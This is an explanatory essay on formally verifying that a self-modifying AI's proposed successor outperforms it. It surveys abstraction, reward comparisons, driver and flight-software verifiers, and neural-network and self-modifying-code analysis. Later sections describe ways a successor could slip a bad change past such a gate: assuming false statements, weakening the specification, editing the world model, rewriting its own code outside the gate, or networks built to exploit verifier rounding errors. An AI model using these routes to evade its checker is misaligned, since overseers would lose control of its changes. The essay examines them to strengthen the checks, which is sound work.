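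Suppose the old program has a utility of n after n steps and the new one has n + 1. The new program is always ahead, but we can never prove this using separate finite abstractions of the two programs, however many blocks they have.

The old program's utility takes infinitely many values, so at least one of its blocks contains infinitely many of them, and these have no upper limit. No block of the new program can lie entirely above that block, so every pair that includes it is bad. The old program returns to this block infinitely often, so the combined graph must have a cycle with a bad pair.

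A joint partition, which divides pairs of states instead of each program's states separately, solves the problem. The difference between the two utilities is always 1, so the only edge from the block for "the new program is ahead" leads back to that block. For the two tanks, using narrower separate blocks also worked as an alternative to tracking the difference, but here no separate blocks are narrow enough.

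Joint partitions may need ranking functions too. If the old utility is 1,000 + n and the new one is 2n, the new program starts 1,000 behind and catches up by one each step. If the only blocks are "behind", "level" and "ahead", an abstract run can stay behind forever. The size of the deficit is a ranking function that rules this out. The same argument works for any starting deficit, so a gate can approve a program that gives up some utility now for a lasting gain later, provided it can show that the deficit shrinks. Catching up at some unspecified time is not enough, since a program and its successors might postpone the gain forever.

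The difference between the two utilities helps only if it behaves more simply than either utility alone. When both programs respond to the same events in a similar way, much of the uncertainty cancels out. If the new program works on entirely different principles, the gate may have to find a less obvious relation between them, or there may be no relation simple enough to use.

### Average reward

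In many designs, including the Gödel machine, utility is the total reward received over time. This total can grow without limit even if each reward is small, so dividing the possible totals into finitely many blocks loses most of the information. A better approach is to bound the reward in each block and compare averages around cycles.

For each pair of blocks (A, B) in the combined graph, where A belongs to the old program and B to the new one, let

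δ(A, B) = lowest reward in B − highest reward in A

This is the smallest gain the new program can make on the old one in that pair. The mean of a cycle is the average of δ over its nodes. Any long run consists of cycles plus a remainder no longer than the number of nodes. If every cycle the programs can reach has a mean of at least m, then after n steps

total of new rewards − total of old rewards ≥ m·n − C

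where C is a constant that depends only on the graph. If m is positive, the right-hand side eventually becomes positive and stays positive. The new total is therefore ahead from some step on, and the same step works for every run. An algorithm that Richard Karp published in 1978 finds the lowest cycle mean in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges.

In the tank example, let the reward in each step be the water level. The old policy still pours in 10 litres every step, while the new one alternates between 30 litres and nothing, starting with 30. After a step with no water added, the new tank may hold close to 16 litres while the old one holds close to 24. This can happen repeatedly, so the new policy's water level does not stay ahead, but its total reward can.

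The old tank is always below 24 litres. We can start with two blocks for the new tank, one for after a filling, when it holds at least 30 litres, and one for after a dry step, when it holds at least 13. These bounds are correct because, subtracting 2 litres for bad weather, a dry step leaves at least 30/2 − 2 = 13 litres, and the next filling brings the tank to at least 13/2 + 30 − 2 = 34.5, which is above the required 30. But the bounds guarantee an average of only (30 + 13)/2 = 21.5 litres, which is less than 24, so the checker returns "unsure".

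The calculation also shows where the blocks are too coarse. In the worst abstract cycle, the tank has 13 litres after a dry step and only 30 after the next filling, but a real tank would have at least 34.5. We can split the first block at 34 litres and the second at 15. From at least 34 litres, a dry step leaves at least 15, and the next filling brings the tank to at least 35.5. The lower parts of the two blocks matter only in the first two steps, and no cycle contains them. Every cycle now averages at least (34 + 15)/2 = 24.5 litres, so the checker approves the change. By these bounds, the new total is higher from the eleventh step on.

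In 2013, Pavol Černý, Thomas Henzinger and Arjun Radhakrishna turned this kind of improvement into a general method called quantitative abstraction refinement. Their procedure calculates a bound from the abstraction, finds the run responsible for that bound, and uses the run to decide where to add detail. Some of their abstractions keep bounds for individual blocks, while others summarise whole stretches of a run. They tried the method on the worst-case running time of programs. The procedure can stop at any time with a valid bound, and more time can only improve the bound. For the new tank, further splits would raise the guaranteed average from 24.5 towards 26 litres, which is the true average in the worst weather.

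For a gate, a numerical bound is better than "unsure". A bound of 21.5 litres when the target is 24 suggests that a little more refinement may be enough, or that a slightly more generous policy would pass.

Some comparisons of averages are undecidable even for finite automata. A mean-payoff automaton reads an infinite sequence of inputs and assigns it the long-run average reward of its run. If several runs are possible on the same inputs, the value is that of the best one. Aldric Degorre and colleagues proved in 2010 that no procedure can decide, for every two such automata, whether the second's value is at least the first's on every input sequence. The difficulty comes from the second automaton, which may have several possible runs on each sequence. If it has no choices, so that the inputs determine its run, the question is decidable in polynomial time.

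A cautious gate can avoid the undecidable question by accepting a new program only if its worst run beats the old program's best, which the cycle calculation can determine. The gate gives no credit for a good run that might exist, because the choices in an abstraction mostly represent information the checker has lost. It may therefore reject a program that would make good choices.

### Discounted reward

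Another common way to add up rewards is to count later ones for less. With a discount factor d greater than 1, the total is

r(0) + r(1)/d + r(2)/d² + r(3)/d³ + …

If d is 2, each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. The sum stays finite, but the early steps can now determine the result, so looking only at cycles is no longer enough.

Suguman Bansal, Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi developed an automaton for comparing such sums in *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018). A comparator reads two sequences of rewards side by side and determines which has the larger total. To see how a finite automaton can do this, let c(n) be the new reward minus the old one at step n. Instead of storing the whole discounted total, keep a scaled lead:

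G(0) = c(0)

G(n) = d × G(n−1) + c(n)

Multiplying the old lead by d at each step expresses it in terms of what rewards are worth now. If the two rewards never differ by more than M, future rewards can change the scaled lead, G, by at most M/(d − 1). Once G rises above M/(d − 1), the new program is certain to have the higher total, and once G falls below −M/(d − 1), it is certain to have the lower one. If G stays between these limits forever, the totals are equal.

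Let d be 2 and let rewards be whole numbers from 0 to 3. Then M and the limit are both 3. Suppose the new program earns 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 while the old one earns 3, 0, 1, 1, 1. The differences are −2, 3, 2, 2, 2, and the scaled lead is −2, −1, 0, 2, 6. The last value is above 3, so later rewards cannot change the result. The automaton needs only nine states, one for each whole number from −3 to 3, plus "won" and "lost".

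This works because d is a whole number, so G is always whole and only finitely many values lie between the limits. If d were 3/2, G could take values in halves, quarters, eighths and so on without end. Bansal's thesis, *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020), reports that a finite comparator of this kind exists if and only if the discount factor is a whole number.

Realistic discounting seldom meets this condition. An AI system that values each reward one per cent less than the one before has a discount factor of about 1.01. The smallest qualifying whole number, 2, makes a reward ten steps away worth less than a thousandth of an immediate one. For other factors, Bansal's thesis develops methods that can be stopped at any time and still give an approximate answer.

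A gate can again avoid much of the difficulty by asking a more cautious question. It needs only the smallest discounted lead that any run through the combined graph can produce. For each pair of blocks p, this value satisfies

V(p) = δ(p) + (1/d) × the smallest V(q) among the pairs q that can follow p

Each pair has one equation, and standard methods can solve these equations for any fraction d greater than 1. If V is positive at the starting pair, the new program has the larger discounted total on every run. Comparators help with harder questions, such as whether the new program has a good enough response to every run of the old one.

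An approximation is also often enough. With a discount of one per cent per step, everything after the first 459 steps carries less than one per cent of the total weight. A gate can calculate the new program's lead over those steps and subtract the most that later rewards could take away. It has to return "unsure" only if the two programs are nearly tied, and then keeping the old one loses little.

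### Expected reward

The methods so far assume that the weather could always turn out as badly as possible. If the gate has some information about probabilities, it can compare expected utilities instead. The usual model is a Markov decision process, a transition system in which a program chooses an action and the next state then depends on chance. Once a policy fixes the actions, chance alone determines which states follow.

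States in the same block may have different probabilities of leading to another block, so an interval abstraction stores the lowest and highest probability for each edge. Suppose a program has to finish a job and loses one unit of utility at each step. Under the new policy, the chance of finishing in the next step is between 0.2 and 0.3 from every state in the block "working". If it were always 0.2, the job would take 5 steps on average, and if it were always 0.3, about 3.3, so the expected loss is between about 3.3 and 5 units. If the old policy's chance is between 0.1 and 0.15, its expected loss is between about 6.7 and 10 units. The new policy's highest possible expected loss is smaller than the old policy's lowest, so the gate can approve the new policy.

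The interval from 3.3 to 5 reflects the information the checker lost by merging states, and splitting the block may narrow it. The interval bounds the expected number of steps, so a single job could still take 20. Unlike a statistical confidence interval, it is certain to contain the true expected number if the probabilities on the edges are correct. Probabilities estimated from data may be wrong, however, and then the gate's decision may be wrong too.

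Without probabilities, "working" would have an edge to itself, and the checker could not rule out the job running forever. Here the chance that the job is still running after n steps is at most 0.8ⁿ, which approaches zero, so the job finishes with probability 1. This argument does not work for the original countdown, because from most positive numbers the chance of reaching zero in the next step is zero, so that program still needs a ranking function. Ranking functions also have a probabilistic version, a quantity whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount in each step. This version is closely related to the supermartingales in Steinhardt's work.

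If the successor can still choose its actions, the checker has to distinguish those choices from the uncertainty that comes from merging states. In 2006, Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker proposed treating the abstraction as a game in which one player chooses which of the merged states the program is really in, and the other chooses the action.

For example, a block might contain two states. In the first, action a succeeds with probability 0.9 and action b with 0.2. In the second, a succeeds with 0.8 and b with 0.3. A program that chooses the better action succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the state. The game gives these numbers as its upper and lower bounds by letting the first player, who picks the state, either help the program or work against it. An abstraction that didn't distinguish the choice of state from the choice of action could only place the probability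 between 0.2 and 0.9. The narrower bounds describe the best the program can do, so a gate may rely on them only if it has checked that the program will choose the better action. Otherwise it should use the wider ones.

We may also need to compare expected utilities jointly. If the new program always earns 1 more than the old one in the same market, its expected utility is 1 higher, even if nobody knows how likely each market is. Separate bounds on the two expectations may still overlap, as the ranges of the day and night rewards did earlier.

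## What has been verified this way

Steinhardt based his case partly on experience, writing in the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that techniques like his had been "extraordinarily successful at reasoning about fairly complex systems". He didn't say which systems he meant, but the best examples from before 2013 are probably Windows device drivers and Airbus flight-control software. In both cases the tools handled large, real programs, but they checked narrow properties and required a lot of manual preparation.

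### Windows device drivers

A driver and Windows call each other's functions, and the driver must satisfy safety properties that restrict the order of the calls. For example, it must alternate between acquiring and releasing a spinlock, a lock that stops two parts of the system from using the same data at once. A driver that acquires the same spinlock twice in a row can freeze the computer.

Microsoft Research built a tool called SLAM to check C programs against rules (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011, *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*). SLAM turns a C program into a "Boolean program", which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only true-or-false variables, each recording whether some predicate holds. SLAM starts with the predicates that appear in the rule and adds others by refinement.

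Suppose a driver acquires a lock if x > 0, copies some data, and then releases the lock if x > 0. The first Boolean program records only whether the driver holds the lock, so it allows each "if" to go either way. One of its runs therefore skips acquiring the lock but still releases it. SLAM checks this run against the C code and finds it impossible, because x would have to be both above zero and not above zero. SLAM then adds the predicate x > 0 and proves the rule using a second Boolean program, which still leaves out the copied data.

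Boolean programs go slightly beyond Steinhardt's sketch. Their procedures can call themselves, so the list of unfinished calls can grow without limit, in which case the model is not a finite automaton. An algorithm can still always determine whether the model can reach an error.

Microsoft combined SLAM with a set of rules for Windows and released the result as Static Driver Verifier. In one test, the tool checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines of code, and all of them together had 450,000. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, with each check limited to 20 minutes. More than 97 per cent ended in either a pass or a bug report. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran the verifier after all its other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

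These figures are much better than those of Terminator and rlive, which check that something eventually happens. Ball and colleagues chose their problem well, because most driver rules depend on the order of calls and on very little of the data. They report that SLAM cannot handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, cannot in practice prove properties that depend on linked data structures in memory, and handles only sequential programs.

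People had to write the checker's rules and test them for mistakes, and a senior manager remarked early on that this took a PhD. The work became easier after the team wrote guidelines in 2007. Experts in formal verification wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules released with Windows 7, and software engineers and interns wrote or revised the rest.

A driver is not a complete program, because Windows decides when to call it and answers its requests. The team therefore also had to write a main procedure that calls the driver in every relevant way, and simplified versions of the Windows functions that the driver calls. A simplified function might return "success" or "failure", and the checker tries both. Ideally it allows everything the real function can do. If it leaves something out, the checker can pass a driver that misbehaves on a real computer.

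The best evidence for Steinhardt's proposal comes from comparing two Microsoft driver interfaces. Microsoft wrote the rules for the older one long after designing it. It developed the rules for the newer one, the Windows Driver Framework, together with the interface, and when a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface. On drivers for the older interface, 3.5 per cent of checks gave no result and 10 per cent of reported defects were false alarms. For the newer one, the figures were 0.04 and 2 per cent. The newer interface is also simpler, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, Steinhardt expected roughly this result when whoever writes the code wants it to pass the check.

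SLAM checks source code, which can differ from the program that runs. *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, by Reps, Lim and colleagues, gives the example of a function that writes four values into an array with room for two. The extra values can overwrite the function's return address, making it jump to the start of another function. A typical source-code analyser may report the array error, but it treats the function as returning to its caller, so it never examines what happens after the jump. Reps and colleagues built a tool that checks the machine code of drivers against similar rules, without needing the source. It reports that the return address may have changed, but it too then analyses the program as if the address had not changed.

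Microsoft no longer supports Static Driver Verifier (SDV). Its *SDV Deprecation Announcement* says the company is concentrating on CodeQL, which treats code as a database that developers can query for suspicious patterns. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project, and a dedicated team at GitHub maintains it, but it isn't designed to prove that a rule holds on every run. Microsoft's reasons for the change are the work of maintaining several tools and writing new checks, and it doesn't complain of wrong answers from SDV. *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, a blog post from August 2026, predicts that the wider method will lose relevance too. It describes checkers that people can understand as valuable, but predicts that this niche will be too small to keep finite-state model checkers relevant.

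### Flight-control software

Patrick Cousot and his colleagues built the analyser Astrée for the programs that control Airbus aircraft. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or producing a number too large for its variable. In November 2003 it proved that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software contain no such errors. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus later used Astrée on the software of the A380.

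It took a long effort to eliminate false alarms. An early version of the analyser raised 1,200 of them on a program of this family. The researchers identified the constructions that caused them and added new kinds of abstraction to handle these, which reduced the number to 11 by their first full report in 2003.

Digital filters, which smooth out sensor readings, show what this involved. A filter might calculate each output x from the two before it, y and z, and a new reading t between −1 and 1:

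x = 1.5y − 0.7z + t

An analyser that tracks only ranges cannot find a limit for x. If y and z lie between −M and M, the most it can conclude is that x lies between −(2.2M + 1) and 2.2M + 1, a wider range than before, and the range goes on growing at every step. The real filter is stable. To prove it, consider the quantity

Q = y² − 1.5yz + 0.7z²

Without a new reading, each step multiplies Q by exactly 0.7, and a reading adds at most 1 to √Q. If the outputs start at zero, √Q therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − √0.7), or about 6.1, so x stays between −14 and 14.

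The values of y and z that satisfy this limit on Q form an ellipse. The ellipse and the region outside it are the two blocks of a finite abstraction that proves the filter safe, so two blocks are again enough once someone has found the right ones. Astrée's designers recognised the pattern and programmed the analyser to look for suitable ellipses, allowing for rounding errors. It could then handle every filter of the same form automatically.

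Astrée works with ranges and relations that have infinitely many possible values, rather than reducing the whole program to a finite automaton. It extrapolates from the first few rounds of a loop so that the analysis ends. Its success therefore supports Steinhardt's general point about conservative approximation more than his particular example. The programs were also unusually suitable because engineers had generated most of the code automatically from diagrams, and it used no recursion or run-time memory allocation.

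### Automatic verifiers today

Static Driver Verifier and Astrée each served one family of programs. General-purpose tools compete every year in SV-COMP, the Competition on Software Verification. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) report that the 2026 competition evaluated 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs. Some of the tasks come from Linux device drivers and standard command-line utilities, and 836 are based on Intel's TDX module, which helps isolate virtual machines from each other.

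Ultimate Automizer won the overall ranking for the fourth year in a row, according to Ultimate's *Awards* page. But SV-COMP (2026) lists CPAchecker first for showing that programs cannot reach an error and Symbiotic first for memory safety.

Automizer also uses finite automata, but differently from Steinhardt. It treats the program as an automaton that produces sequences of statements. It picks a sequence that leads to an error and tries to prove that no real run can follow it. For example, a program might set x to zero, raise it any number of times and then report an error if x is negative. Automizer can rule out one such sequence by proving that x starts at zero and never falls, and the same proof works however many times the program raises x. Automizer then builds an automaton for all the sequences that the proof covers, removes them, and picks another that leads to an error. When none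 are left, it has proved the program safe.

The competition's rules discourage wrong answers, but a tool can give some and still gain points overall. Under the long-standing scoring, a tool gains 2 points for correctly reporting that a program has the property and loses 32 for reporting it incorrectly. A tool that guessed would therefore gain points on average if it was right more than 94 per cent of the time (32/34). A gate that makes many decisions would need to be right far more often. The competition partly addresses this by having verifiers produce witnesses, which are files containing evidence for their answers, and checking them with separate tools. This year these tools analysed 229,118 witnesses.

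The competition tests C programs for six properties. A program must never call a given function (usually one that signals an error), use memory incorrectly, leave memory allocated when it ends, overflow a signed integer, or let its parallel parts interfere over the same data. The sixth property is that the program always ends, and it is the only one that requires something to eventually happen.

Proving these properties falls far short of proving that a change is good in the long run, because none of them specifies what the program is for. The flight-control software could pass Astrée's analysis and still fly the aircraft into the ground, because the analyser has no model of an aircraft. Steinhardt's condition requires a model of the world, a measure of utility, and a comparison of two policies over unlimited time. In 2013, he could cite remarkable successes in proving that complex programs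 avoid certain mistakes, but no system of similar size that anyone had proved better than its predecessor. A gate could still use the simpler properties, for example to prevent a successor from writing to the memory that holds the gate.

### Proofs about neural networks

The successes of 2013 involved code written line by line by people or by tools they had designed. One commenter challenged Steinhardt to prove how a neural network behaves, saying that people had tried and nobody had the faintest idea how to do it. Another said one would want to prove that if the world is in a state of kind X and an AI's inputs are of kind Y, its outputs are always of kind Z, but thought nobody knew where to start for many popular designs. Steinhardt called this "flat-out false" and replied that program analysis can in principle prove any such statement if X, Y and Z can be written down formally.

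In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that can prove statements of this form. They tested it on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. That version consisted of 45 neural networks, each with five inputs (such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft), 300 artificial neurons, and five outputs that score the possible advice. Reluplex proved that a network never advises that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, for all 42 networks on which the researchers tested this property. Some of the proofs of other properties took many hours.

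Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero if it isn't (the neuron is "off"). Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula and easy to analyse. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex avoids checking most of the combinations by deciding whether a neuron is on or off only when the proof depends on it.

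Later tools mostly calculate bounds first and split cases only where the bounds are too loose. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs their sum. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds puts the sum between 0 and 2. This is too loose to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. If we split the inputs at zero, one neuron outputs 0 in each half, so the sum is at most 1 and the claim holds. This is the same method as splitting a block of the tank, except that the proof covers one pass through a network instead of a run.

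Researchers have compared such tools since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The tool α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang, won every year from 2021 to 2025. It runs on graphics processors, so it can calculate bounds for many cases at once. The competition's networks have ranged from the small ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, while the largest language models have thousands of times as many.

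The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the property being checked as well as the number of parameters. For VGG-16, the property was robustness, which means that very small changes to a particular image don't alter the network's answer. Steinhardt thought in 2013 that a similar property was at the edge of what researchers could prove. Robustness concerns only a tiny region around one image, and it doesn't imply that the network's answer is correct there or elsewhere. Nobody can formally specify which arrays of pixels show a dog, so for most image classifiers the X, Y and Z of the interesting theorem are missing.

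When the right answer has a formal definition, researchers can prove more. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower limits on the networks' accuracy over all possible inputs. They found that a better understanding of how a network worked allowed shorter proofs, though the shortest proofs gave weaker guarantees. The proofs required people to study a very simple network in great detail.

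Rounding errors can also make a verifier give wrong results. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed how to construct a network that exploits these errors, so that the verifier certifies it as robust when it is not. A long search for acceptable successors could find such an error.

### Learned controllers

To establish what happens when a network acts repeatedly, a checker needs more than a theorem about the network's output. It has to combine the network with a model of its surroundings. One way is to divide the states of the surroundings into blocks, bound the network's output in each block, and use those bounds to find the edges, which show which blocks can lead to which.

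Suppose a network controls the leaky tank and has learned to pour in 40 − x/2 litres when the level is x. Half of the water leaks away, so the next level is x/2 + 40 − x/2 + d = 40 + d, which is always between 38 and 42 litres. In the block 20–30, the network pours in between 25 and 30 litres, and half the level is between 10 and 15, so the checker calculates that the next level is between 10 + 25 − 2 = 33 and 15 + 30 + 2 = 47. This range is 14 litres wide instead of 4 because the calculation doesn't account for the network pouring less when the tank is fuller. Over many steps, this loss of precision can make the result useless, so good tools keep track of how the output depends on the input, or use smaller blocks.

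Edoardo Bacci and David Parker (2022) applied this approach to learned policies in which a neural network sets the probability of each action. Their method covers the possible states with regions and calculates the lowest and highest probability that the network gives each action anywhere in a region. These ranges form an interval abstraction of the kind used to compare expected rewards. A probabilistic model checker then calculates an upper limit on the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps. If the limit is too high, the method splits the regions where the network's probabilities vary most. Bacci and Parker tested it on small standard problems, including a bouncing ball, a pendulum and a car keeping its distance from the one in front.

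The fixed number of steps matters because the total chance of failure grows with each step. Suppose the chance of failure in each step is between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent in every region. Over ten steps, the total chance is between about 1 and 3 per cent, which may be good enough to approve a policy. Over a thousand steps, it is between about 63 and 95 per cent. Even a bound that is tight for one step may be too loose to be useful over a long run, and a self-modifying program is meant to run for a long time.

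For some systems, a Lyapunov function can prove that a controller works forever. It assigns each state a number that falls as the system moves and reaches zero only at the target. It is much like a ranking function, but for systems that approach their goal gradually. Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024) trained neural controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions and verified both with α,β-CROWN. If the check succeeds, the system approaches its target from every starting point in some region and stays near it.

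Haoyu Li and colleagues (2025) trained controllers whose verified regions were between 5 and 150,000 times as large as those of earlier methods, depending on the system. Their verifier was between 40 and 10,000 times as fast as a general solver. The systems were still simulated and had only a handful of variables, such as an inverted pendulum. But the property is a genuine eventuality, and the researchers obtained the proofs by training each controller to be easy to verify. This is the closest that work on neural networks has come to Steinhardt's picture of a program that tailors its changes to what its checker can verify.

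### When the model of the world is wrong

The equations of a pendulum are well known, but Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that most of what matters in AI safety has no comparable equations. Formal proofs start from a complete set of rules, which biology, for example, lacks. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require rules for how it affects the human body. Even with perfect rules, he argued, a proof would require more accurate data about the present state of the world than anyone could collect. He concluded that strong guarantees against major threats from AI are very unlikely in the near term.

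This also applies to Steinhardt's proposal, since every result about program X depends on propagateWorldState. It applies much less to the device drivers, which were surrounded mostly by other software with readable code. Astrée needed only the possible ranges of its inputs.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a programme called "guaranteed safe AI", which treats modelling the world as a main part of the problem. It has three components: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, relative to the model, that the system meets the specification. People could inspect the model and the specification separately from the AI system. A reply to Dickson's post criticises him for answering more extreme claims by other researchers and never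 engaging with this proposal.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to leave many possibilities open, as the simplified Windows functions did, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The guarantee holds as long as the truth is among those possibilities. This answers part of Dickson's objection, but allowing more possibilities makes policies harder to approve. In the tank example, the weather adds or removes up to 2 litres, and the checker approves a policy as an improvement on 10 only if it pours in more than 14 litres. If we are less sure about the weather and allow for 5 litres either way, the policy has to pour in more than 20. A model that covers everything that might happen to an AI system in the world could leave very few policies that the checker can approve.

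Caution also helps only with the possibilities someone thought to include. If the tank cracks and starts to lose nine-tenths of its water in each step, allowing for worse weather may not be enough. One remedy is to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and to switch to a simple, safe backup controller if an observation falls outside the predicted range. The gate for the tank could do this easily, but in systems where a single mistake is irreversible, the comparison may come too late.

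Cameras make verification harder because a model of the world would have to describe which images a scene can produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They trained a second network to generate images from the aircraft's position and heading, connected the two, and verified the combination. The proof covers only images the second network can generate, so it doesn't apply if a shadow or a patch of snow falls outside that range.

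The British government's research agency ARIA has since funded work along the lines of guaranteed safe AI, with a budget of £59 million for a programme that Dalrymple designed. Supporters of formal methods still disagree about the idea. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, favours formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. That criticism seems right for claims that go all the way from a proof to the safety of an AI system in the world. The proofs about drivers and aircraft software were of much more modest claims, which is one reason they succeeded.

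### Machine-proposed invariants

Steinhardt assumed that the system proposing a change could choose one that is easy to check. In 2013 this was speculation, because people had to supply most of the ideas a proof needed, like the ellipse for the filter or the predicate x = y for the two counters. Language models can now supply some of them.

Adharsh Kamath and colleagues (2023) used a language model to generate candidate loop invariants and a checker to test them. For the two counters, the candidates might be that x = y, that x is never negative, and that x never exceeds 100. The checker tests whether one round of the loop preserves all three, finds that a round can break the third, and discards it. It then retests the other two, since either might have depended on the third. If the surviving candidates are enough to prove the claim, the proof is sound, however poor the discarded ones were.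 The method solved fewer problems than Ultimate Automizer, but it solved some that Automizer could not.

Speed is a harder test, since a suggestion is useful only if it saves more time than it takes. Anjiang Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how often suggestions from language models made a verifier faster. They concluded that verifiers built on language models did not yet have a significant advantage over Automizer. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a speed-up in 8.8 per cent of cases with one attempt and 22.1 per cent with the best of sixteen. Further training on examples raised Qwen3-Coder's figure from 8 to 29.2 per cent. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

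Results have been better where a human programmer would normally supply the invariants. The built-in verifier of the programming language Dafny usually needs hints, such as loop invariants, to prove that a program meets its specification. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) report that the share of existing Dafny programs for which language models could supply enough hints rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

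In another test, models received only a specification and had to write both the program and its proof, which is closer to what a self-modifying program would have to do. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Most of the problems required short programs, and the figures can't be compared directly because the problems differed between languages. But the results show that a machine can write code that passes a sound check, and that success depends heavily on the checker.

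Dafny lets a programmer tell the verifier to assume a statement without proof, and a program that assumes something false can be proved to satisfy any specification. A proposer could also get a bad change accepted by weakening the specification or changing the model of the world. A gate built on such a system would therefore have to fix the specification and the model in advance and reject any proposal that adds its own assumptions.

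## Programs that rewrite their own code

The analyses described so far assume that a program's instructions stay the same while it runs. Steinhardt's gate can satisfy this assumption, because it reads the text of chooseAction2 before installing it and the text then stays fixed until the next approved change. But a program that can write to its own memory may also change its code without going through the gate, and a proof about the old text then no longer applies to the code that runs.

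### Code as part of the state

Suppose the leaky tank has a controller with three instructions:

```
1: pour in 10 litres
2: replace the number in line 1 with 40
3: go to line 1
```

The leak and the weather act whenever line 1 runs. The program pours in 10 litres once and 40 litres every time after that, so a tank that starts with 5 litres passes 70 litres by the fifth round at the latest. An analyser that treats the program's text as fixed models the loop as always pouring in 10 litres, and reports that the same tank never reaches 24 litres. The analyser is not sound, because it approves an unsafe program.

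The remedy is to include the program's text in the state, which then consists of the water level, the line that runs next, and the text of all three lines. The controller becomes an ordinary transition system, and the proof that every real run has a matching abstract run works as before. The blocks now have to group programs as well as water levels.

A block can contain infinitely many programs. Suppose line 2 instead replaces the number in line 1 with any number from 10 to 30. Let one block contain every state in which the tank has less than 70 litres, line 1 pours in at most 30, and lines 2 and 3 have their original wording. From such a state, line 1 keeps the level below 70 litres, as in the earlier proof about a tank program with changing policies. Line 2 puts a permitted number into line 1, and line 3 changes neither the water nor the text. No step leaves the block, so the tank never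 overflows. The earlier proof depended on the assumption that the program cannot change its 30-litre limit. Here the definition of the block requires line 2 to keep its original wording, and the checker has to confirm that no instruction writes to that line.

In machine code, instructions are numbers stored in the same memory as the data. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) gives an example with three instructions, the last of which overwrites one byte of the second. The second instruction originally puts a number on the stack, and the new byte turns it into a jump. In a similar example, the new jump leads to a call that copies a file. An analyser that ignored the change would conclude that the program can never make this call.

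Most analysers start from a control-flow graph, which shows which instruction can follow which. Reps and colleagues point out that this graph is not well defined if the instruction at an address can change. One of their tools, CodeSurfer/x86, assumes the code is fixed but reports any place where the program might write into it. A gate could use such a check to make sure a successor changes its code only by submitting a proposal, but it would then have to reject any program that modifies itself in another way.

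### Discovering the code while it runs

Thakur, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Directed Proof Generation for Machine Code*, present MCVETO, which they believed was the first model checker to handle self-modifying code. It checks whether a program can reach a given target address, which is a safety question. It starts with two blocks, "the next instruction is at the target" and "the next instruction is somewhere else", and assumes that any instruction in the second block might lead to either. This abstraction is sound for every program because it assumes nothing about the code. MCVETO then improves it as follows:

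1. Run the program on some input. At each step, read the instruction that memory holds at that moment.
2. Turn this run into a graph. Moments with the same address and the same instruction become one node, and an extra node stands for everything the run did not explore. Combine this graph with the current abstraction, keeping only the paths that both allow.
3. Look for a path from the start to the target. If there is none, the program is safe.
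4. Otherwise, find an edge on the path whose first node some real run has reached and whose second node none has. Ask a solver whether some input would take the program along the known run and then across this edge.
5. If there is such an input, go back to step 1 and use it. If not, split the first node to remove the false connection, and go back to step 3.

For ordinary code, the address is enough to identify a node. MCVETO can handle code that changes because it identifies each node by both address and instruction. In the first tank controller, line 1 would have one node for pouring in 10 litres and another for pouring in 40.

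Thakur and colleagues tested MCVETO on a self-modifying program of 21 instructions. MCVETO took 959 seconds and 188 refinements to prove that the program never reaches one target, and 0.016 seconds to find a run that reaches another. Four of their other tests, on programs of 49 to 253 instructions, exceeded the twenty-minute limit. These programs are far smaller than the drivers that SLAM checked. Thakur and colleagues left open whether sound analysis of machine code has to take this much computation or whether a tool could take advantage of most code being well behaved.

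In principle, MCVETO accepts programs that rewrite themselves in any way, because it decodes whatever instructions it finds. But it may never finish, and a program that keeps writing new instructions could make it add nodes to its abstraction forever. It also can't check that something eventually happens.

### A run as a sequence of programs

In *Modelling Metamorphism by Abstract Interpretation*, Dalla Preda, Giacobazzi and colleagues model how the program text itself changes. They study metamorphic malware, which keeps rewriting itself into equivalent programs that look different to evade virus scanners. They define a program as the contents of memory together with the address of the first instruction. They divide a run into phases, and a new phase begins whenever the program overwrites an instruction that it will execute later.

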